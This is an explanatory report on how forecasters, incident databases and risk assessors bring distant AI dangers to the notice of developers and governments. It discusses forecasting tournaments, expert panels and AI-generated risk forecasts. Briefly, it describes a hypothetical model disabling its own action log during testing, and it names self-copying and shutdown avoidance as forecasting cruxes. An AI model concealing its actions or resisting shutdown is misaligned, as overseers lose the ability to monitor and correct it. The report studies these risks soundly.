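# How Forecasting, Incident Reporting and Risk Assessment Bring Distant AI Dangers to the Attention of Developers and Governments

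## What makes a distant danger salient, and which institutions try to make it so?

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) have already happened, and courts, regulators and newspapers can examine them. Others have not happened yet, or have happened only in small or ambiguous forms. For example, an AI system might escape its developers' control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a danger is distant if it is far off in time or unlike anything the people deciding about it have experienced. Forecasters, incident reporters and risk assessors try to bring distant AI dangers to these people's attention, writing mainly for the companies that build AI and the governments that might regulate it. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events, incident reporters collect records of harms and near misses, and risk assessors examine AI systems to judge what could go wrong.

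A danger's salience is how much attention it gets from people deciding what to do, which is separate from how likely or severe it is. Uptake is the use of a warning in making a decision. If a minister quotes a forecast in a speech and then changes nothing, the danger has become more salient, but the warning has had no uptake.

### From a warning to its effect

Before a warning can change anything, someone has to detect a signal, interpret it and report it. Someone else then has to notice the report, accept it and act on it. An invented case shows how each step can fail. A company is testing a new AI model before release, and in one run out of several hundred, the model switches off the log of its actions.

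| Step | How the warning fails |
|---|---|
| Detect | The model finished its task, so nobody reads the record of the run. |
| Interpret | A tester reads the record and takes the missing log for a bug in the test software. |
| Report | The tester suspects concealment but mentions it only to a colleague over lunch. |
| Notice | The tester writes it up, and the release committee never gets as far as the appendix. |
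| Accept | The committee reads the appendix and puts a single odd run down to chance. |
| Act | The committee believes the finding and releases the model anyway, because a rival is about to launch. |

Even a warning that gets through all six steps may do no good. The committee might delay the release and add a second log, but the model could switch that off too, leaving the danger unchanged. Or the missing log might really have been a bug, in which case the company has delayed its product over a false alarm. It takes separate evidence to show that a warning is correct, that anyone notices it, that it changes a decision and that the decision reduces the danger.

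Researchers in other fields have described similar ladders. Landry and colleagues, in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, followed social science findings from transmission to application and found that the main barriers lay at the first step, sending results to anyone at all. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings of violent conflict, focus on later steps. They ask why policymakers accept some warnings and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others, and treat this as a problem of persuasion.

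### Why distant dangers get little attention

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability*. In one of their ten studies, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter.

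People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, which usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event has never happened, people instead try to imagine a story that leads from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable story, they consider the event impossible or very unlikely, but if one compelling story comes to mind, the event seems probable and other stories become harder to think of. A film about an accidental nuclear war can therefore raise a viewer's estimate of the risk without supplying any evidence. Tversky and Kahneman did not test these claims by experiment in their article, but they quote field research by the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper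 limit of the loss worth worrying about.

*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) examines why global warming alarmed climate scientists so much more than it alarmed the public. Weber argues that worry moves people to take precautions, and that living through bad consequences makes them worry more than reading statistics about a hazard does.

Weber's main experimental evidence that the two routes differ comes from a card game for real money, which she ran with two colleagues. Every card in one deck paid $9, while the other deck had 45 cards that paid $10 and five that paid nothing. The average draw from either deck was worth $9. When participants learned about the decks by sampling cards, only 24% chose the sure $9. In a second experiment, participants saw the same odds as pie charts, and 72% chose it. Weber attributes the gap to the weight people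 give recent outcomes. People who learn by sampling give a rare loss too little weight because it usually hasn't happened lately, but too much just after it happens. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because samplers and chart readers also differed in a game with no rare outcomes. When the choice was between a sure $1 and an even chance of $2, 58% of the samplers took the sure dollar, compared with 24% of those who saw charts.

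Pie charts made people in the game more careful about the rare loss, but published climate statistics did not have the same effect. Weber argues that a described risk frightens people when it seems catastrophic, new and beyond their control. In 2006 many Americans pictured global warming as slow, familiar and manageable. People also think about far-off events in abstract terms, while the costs of preventing them are concrete and immediate. In Dutt and Gonzalez's study of climate risk, people who read descriptions of the consequences took more risks when those consequences came late, but people who learned from experience did not. A sudden AI catastrophe might frighten people more easily than gradual warming because it would be new and hard to control, though they can still only read about it.

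Frightening people also has drawbacks. Weber reports a study of Argentine farmers who worked through the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. She calls this a finite pool of worry. She also describes a single-action bias, a tendency to take one precaution, feel safer and stop there. Farmers who could store grain, for instance, were less likely to have crop insurance. That correlation is weak evidence for a bias, because farmers who can store grain may need insurance less. If the bias is real, a company or government that has responded to a warning with one visible measure may believe it has done enough.

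### Voters, relief and preparedness

Elected officials have a further reason to neglect distant dangers if voters do not reward them for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American data on floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters. They combined county records of disaster damage and federal spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their basic model was:

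*incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error*

Relief means spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness means spending beforehand, such as on flood control. Both cover the three years before an election, and both enter the model as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county effects control for fixed differences between counties, and the year effects control for national swings, so the estimates rest on changes within a county from one election to the next.

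Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that the average dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. An additional dollar would probably prevent less, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

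Healy and Malhotra found that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Almost all preparedness spending is also collective, so they could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were paid to individuals. Simple impatience among voters did not fit the data well, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

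A disaster elsewhere can make a distant danger salient for a while. In January 2005 experts were already calling the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, although the experts' warning had not changed. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, and the measure passed comfortably even in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from it directly.

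*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% would do the reverse. Support held up after respondents read opposing arguments. The sample was not random, and respondents gave up nothing by favoring prevention, but ballot measures on disaster prevention also pass about as often as other ballot measures. These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, which measured votes, because people can want prevention and still fail to reward a president for levees they have never heard of. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, not to a lack of experience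 with disasters. On this reading, the obstacle is low salience more than indifference, and better publicity for prevention could do some good. Work to prevent an AI disaster has the same handicap as a levee, because its benefits are collective and there is no visible event when it succeeds.

### What makes a warning usable

Attention alone does not get a warning used. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific knowledge reached people making decisions about water, farming, fisheries and El Niño, a recurring disturbance of the Pacific climate. They concluded that information has to pass three tests at once in the eyes of the people meant to use it. A 2003 article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, made the same case, drawing on more than 30 case studies by the count in *Volcano alert level systems*, which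 applies the tests to eruption warnings. The tests are:

- Relevance: the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives in time for it. The Global Biodiversity Assessment answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty were not asking, and they largely ignored it.
- Credibility: the user finds the information technically sound and its source trustworthy. Users who cannot check the science themselves go by who took part and how.
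- Legitimacy: the user thinks the process was fair and took different interests into account. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists.

Cash and colleagues call the first of these "salience", by which they mean relevance to a decision rather than attention. Officials may all be talking about a danger even though no available report helps any of them choose what to do about it.

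A warning that does well on two of the tests can still fail the third, and efforts to improve it on one test often weaken it on another. Scientists who work closely with decision-makers learn which questions matter to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the answers. Keeping a distance protects the scientists' credibility, but they risk answering questions nobody has. Including more groups can make the process fairer, but it can also broaden the subject until it no longer fits anyone's decision. Audiences can also disagree about the same warning. State officials may trust their own geologists' survey of an aquifer while local landowners reject it because they think the geologists don't know the local ground.

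These conflicts can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, a water district manager and an agricultural adviser acted as go-betweens while scientists built a model of the local aquifer. Farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and federal scientists kept their own peer review. Several Texas districts had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s, their managers were ready to limit pumping but lacked the information to convince local people that limits were worthwhile.

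A risk assessor inside an AI company can see a model before release and report in time to affect the decision to release it, but outsiders have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product. An outside assessor may be easier to believe but may see the model too late to affect that decision.

### Forecasters, incident reporters and risk assessors

A forecasting body collects and publishes explicit predictions, usually as probabilities. On the website Metaculus, for example, people estimate the chances of future events, including advances in AI, and anyone can later compare the estimates with what happened. Forecasters can address a danger that has no precedent. Their forecasts are description in Weber's sense, because they give readers a number for something they have not lived through.

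Incident reporters collect accounts of events in which an AI system played a part in harm, and some also collect near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. One example is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports. Its records describe real events, so they supply the ready examples that the availability heuristic relies on. They may also mislead readers who assume that the worst case on file is the worst that can happen, as recent floods misled the flood plain managers.

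A risk assessor examines AI systems, or the wider evidence about them, and judges what harm they could do and how likely it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Assessors can find a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it, but they still have to judge how it would lead to harm outside the test.

One organisation may do more than one of these three kinds of work, and both states and non-sovereign actors do them. A state can make and enforce law in its territory, so it can respond to a warning by ordering a company to act. Non-sovereign actors, which include companies, nonprofits, expert panels and international organisations, have no such power, although a company can withhold a dangerous product of its own without anyone's permission. The European Union is not a state, but its member states have given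 it the power to make binding law and to fine companies that break it, so in AI regulation it acts much more like a state than like an expert panel.

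## How do forecasters estimate AI dangers that have not happened?

Forecasters rely on people's judgments because there are no past AI catastrophes to calculate a frequency from. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has produced many of the best-known estimates, but its research director, the economist Ezra Karger, acknowledges that they are shaky. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Karger publishes the estimates anyway because people at hearings and workshops on AI already assume that the danger is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large, and a stated probability gives them something specific to dispute.

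### From a question to a number

A forecasting question needs an event that outsiders could verify and a date by which it must happen, and "Will AI become dangerous?" has neither. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. One question asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The participants included experts on the threats and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

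The tournament had four stages between June and October 2022, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Participants made forecasts individually, then refined them in teams and explained their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. The institute reported each group's median, the middle forecast when all are ranked, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the median was 12% among 30 AI experts and 2.13% among 88 superforecasters. For AI causing human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

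Once a deadline has passed, anyone can score the forecasts. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

*penalty = (p − o)²*

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident mistake scores 1, although some researchers use a version that doubles these scores. Forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, because if the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

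### How little one outcome can show

The tournament's two forecasts for 2100 would score as follows:

| Forecast | Penalty if there is no AI catastrophe | Penalty if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 12% | 0.0144 | 0.7744 |
| Superforecasters, 2.13% | 0.0005 | 0.9579 |

If the century ends without an AI catastrophe, the superforecasters will have beaten the experts by 0.014 points. That margin is too small to show who was right, because both groups thought that no catastrophe was by far the most likely outcome. Suppose a judge first considers the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% equally likely to be the true chance of a catastrophe. A century without one has a probability of 88% if the experts are right and 97.87% if the superforecasters are, so it should raise the judge's confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to about 53%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence,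 raising confidence in the experts to about 85%, but by then it would be too late to use the forecast to prevent it.

Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they make the same kind of forecast every day. If one forecaster gives a 12% chance of rain on each of 100 days and another gives 2%, the first expects about 12 wet days and the second about two, so by the end of the season it is fairly clear who was closer. The question about 2100 will have only one outcome. The 2030 question will be settled sooner, but its result will probably separate the two groups' scores even less. The experts' 0.35% was 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, yet if nothing happens by 2030, their penalties will differ by about 0.00001.

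*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for small probabilities. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens, and no later forecast can make up for it, while the worst Brier penalty is finite. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives people a reason to think about whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million. But if a century passes and nothing happens, the logarithmic score provides little more evidence than the Brier score about who forecast better. The experts would score −0.13 and the superforecasters −0.02.

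Karger and colleagues point to research showing that people give near-zero probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them. A survey about extinction could therefore inflate the estimates it collects, and officials who never see such a survey may have no estimate at all.

Some researchers want scoring rules that penalize underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates, because underestimates could lead to more deaths. Karger and colleagues would instead keep the forecasts unbiased and let policymakers decide afterwards how much caution to apply. If officials ignore risks below 1%, researchers should explain to them why such a small risk to a billion people matters. Inflating the forecast would draw attention to the danger for a while but damage the forecasters' credibility.

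### Short questions as a test of long ones

If good short-range forecasters tended to agree about 2100, their record might show whose estimate to trust. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute compared them with the forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

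Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved, while experts gave 24.6%. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

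Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the results on these short-term questions don't show which group's estimates for 2100 deserve more trust.

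The superforecasters' misses on AI still matter because their low risk estimates depended partly on AI arriving slowly. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, exists by 2070. Their median estimate was 1%. In the tournament, the same people had put extinction from AI at 0.225% without that assumption. Someone who thinks AI is progressing faster than the superforecasters expected has a reason to raise their original figure, but can't tell from four related measures of progress how far to raise it.

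### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so Karger and colleagues proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, organizers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The results are available within days. If the teams can't collude and each expects the other to work hard, the best way to predict the other team's answer should be to look for the true one. For questions with deadlines after 2030, participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and superforecasters.

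Reciprocal scoring can reward teams for agreeing even when they are wrong. If both teams have read the same misleading article, they will predict each other's forecasts well. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and treat reciprocal scores as an imperfect substitute that researchers should check against real outcomes wherever possible.

In the tournament, participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to be less worried. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters also outscored experts, but Hadshar points out that the two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well, and that the superforecasters gained their lead by predicting other superforecasters' views. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they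 may just know how their friends think. Reciprocal accuracy correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that it correlates with accuracy about the distant future.

### Why argument did not close the gap

The tournament also gave the two groups a chance to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

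One explanation was that participants had not engaged deeply enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It recruited 11 experts who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds.

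The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics gave this a chance of about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Because they thought the finding so unlikely, the possibility of it added only about 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009 percentage points, to the expected change in their estimate. For the median pair of participants, the answer to one of the top cruxes would on average close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

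The two sides agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by that year. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a collapse in population or well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. They differed mainly over timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group tended to reason from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived.

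A government that waits for these groups to agree could therefore wait well past 2030, but it might not need to. In surveys during the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks and the largest share of 100 extra researchers. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

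Events may change forecasters' views more than debate does. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed several hundred experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. In the first wave and again nine months later, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. The question covered impact of any kind, good or bad, so the results do not show that the groups are converging on risk.

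### What counts as a catastrophe

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about two sizes of AI disaster. The smaller was an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. The larger was the death of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within a five-year period. The experts' median for this was 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

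*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, set its threshold between these two. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks in three rounds. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

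The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01% by 2030 |
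| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.35% by 2030 |
| LEAP, experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030 |
| LEAP, experts, 2026 | An AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Delphi study, experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21.5% by 2030 |

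The Delphi figure is about 70 times LEAP's estimate for 2030, but most of that gap need not reflect disagreement. Financial losses alone can meet the Delphi threshold, so a "catastrophe" in the experts' estimates does not have to involve mass death. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year.

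Another difference is that LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a few high answers can pull up. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 40%, their median is 1% and their mean is just over 10%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the choice of average probably matters here.

Combining the Delphi estimates as if the risks were independent could overstate the overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The study did not estimate a combined chance and warns against inferring a high one, because the risks overlap, so the same event could count under several headings.

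The Delphi study also asked who should deal with each risk, which the tournament and LEAP did not. Experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organizations). Both typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable.

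Naming someone to act could make a warning easier to use, but the experts gave a single rating for "responsible", which covered being able to reduce a risk, having a duty to reduce it, and contributing to the harm. A regulator therefore can't tell from a high score whether the experts thought it had the skills to act or only the obligation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* proposes policies based on the study, including enforceable rules for developers and more international coordination. The experts did not assess whether any particular rule would work, so those proposals rest mainly on the argument that competition puts a developer who slows down for safety at a disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit.

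### What a conditional forecast adds

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. LEAP's ninth wave described several possible speeds of AI progress up to 2030 and asked for the risk of catastrophe in each case. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity were:

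| Deadline | Slow progress | No assumption about progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

For any one forecaster, the overall risk should be an average of the risks in the different scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is:

*P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)*

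A regulator who has only the 2% figure for 2050 can't tell whether the danger is steady, like the danger from asteroids, or large in one kind of future and small in another. With the conditional forecasts, the regulator knows to watch the speed of progress and roughly how far to revise the estimate as evidence comes in. If it is clear in 2028 that AI is heading for the rapid scenario, the regulator can use an estimate for 2050 nearer 5% than 2% without running a new survey. The regulator could also write rules in advance that take effect only if progress is rapid, which might be easier to defend than heavy restrictions now.

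How AI compares with other dangers also depends on the scenario. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. An agency dividing its budget between pandemics, nuclear war and AI would therefore want to know which pace to expect.

Some conditional forecasts cover nearer harms, so people can check them soon. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. LEAP's experts expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. But people can score only the forecast for the scenario that happens, and they may disagree about which one did.

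The fivefold difference for 2050 doesn't measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because the survey can't separate the effect of faster progress from other causes. Panelists wrote in their comments that faster progress adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid AI progress may also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation, and those could cause part of the extra risk.

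To judge a policy, a regulator needs forecasts of the danger with and without it. Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal defines a policy's benefit as the probability of the event without the policy minus the probability with it. By this measure, halving a risk of one in 1,000 is worth 100 times as much as halving a risk of one in 100,000. They also warn against choosing policies only by their benefit per dollar. For example, an agency with $100 million to spend on a single policy should prefer one that costs $100 million and cuts a risk by 2% to one that costs $1 million and cuts it by 1%.

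The Delphi study asked experts to imagine that organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and the estimates for all risks stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts may have pictured different policies. A minister can therefore learn from the study that experts expect precautions to help, but not which ones to adopt.

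### Who joins a panel, and what they think the question means

People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend weeks forecasting its dangers. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the Delphi study, 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. Experts rated only risks in their own specialties, and Saeri and colleagues think experts may be especially concerned about those risks.

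LEAP set out to recruit more broadly, among highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for practically the same event. The estimate was lower even though AI advanced quickly between the two surveys, plausibly because different people took part, although the surveys also differed in length and format. Superforecasters have a selection problem too, because they earned their status by answering short-range questions about a world that mostly stayed the same.

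How a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. When researchers changed how they asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer fell from 5% to one in 15 million. Few people have an intuitive sense of probabilities this small, and they may take a cue from the answer format. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but not with such small ones.

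LEAP had to correct a report because of wording. Its first survey wave asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. Experts answered 23% on average. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked for the share of panelists who would choose that description.

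The probability of rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel expected to report it. For example, a panelist might think that rapid progress has a 5% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to report it if it happens and 20% to report it if it does not. Their best answer to LEAP's question is then 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, which is 23%. Some panelists probably thought LEAP was asking for the probability itself, so nobody can now recover that probability from the data. The institute corrected the text in November 2025. It had chosen the unusual format because a panel vote in 2030 will give a definite result to score, while people could keep disputing whether progress had been rapid. The error does not affect the ninth wave's conditional forecasts, which assume a scenario. But a regulator who wants to combine those forecasts into one number needs a probability for each scenario,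 which this question does not provide.

Even a clear question can exclude the event people care about. In its ninth wave, LEAP asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count under LEAP's rules because the models had already been released.

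### Forecasts made by AI models

On September 11, 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. It reports the median forecast from four leading models. The first forecasts gave a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the experts in LEAP had forecast 2%.

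AI models can answer hundreds of related questions without getting tired, and the institute can repeat the exercise whenever there is news. AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. Each model predicted how the best AI system would score on an index of capabilities six months later, then estimated the risk assuming the score matched the 75th percentile of its prediction. That assumption made the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 about 1.4 times as high.

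The Forecasting Research Institute bases its case for taking the models seriously partly on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting ability, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. But ForecastBench measures accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to score, and among the people in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk. A good record on these questions therefore can't show that either the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% or the AI models' estimate of 12.3% is right.

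*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises two general concerns about such tests. The first is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model, for instance through its training data. Leakage can inflate a model's record on past events but can't help it forecast events in 2050. The second is that good test results may not carry over to real-world forecasting. This gap is especially large when the test covers ordinary events and the forecast concerns something unprecedented.

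Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than agreement between four independent forecasters. Two of AIRO's first four models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, which may include the tournament's results, so their median could partly repeat what people have already said. The dashboard includes questions with deadlines as short as six months, and forecasts of smaller harms, such as cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. These will build up a track record much sooner than the forecasts for 2100, and on questions closer to the danger itself.

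## What do trend charts and scenarios communicate, and to whom?

A trend chart shows readers what is changing and how quickly, while a forecast of catastrophe gives them only a number. The chart plots measurements of AI systems over several years, and readers can extend the line themselves. A scenario turns the extended line into a story with dates. The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A small group of forecasters based the best-known scenario, AI 2027, partly on that chart and published it in April 2025.

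### How METR measures a time horizon

Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years. Models fail nearly every task when a test is new but later pass nearly all of them, so researchers have to write a harder test. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, said that comparing results across such tests was messy, so METR wanted one scale that could cover many years. It chose the time people take to do each task. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated reliability, often 50%.

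METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. The easiest take people a few seconds, such as spotting which of several files probably contains a password. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it takes an engineer about eight hours.
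2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
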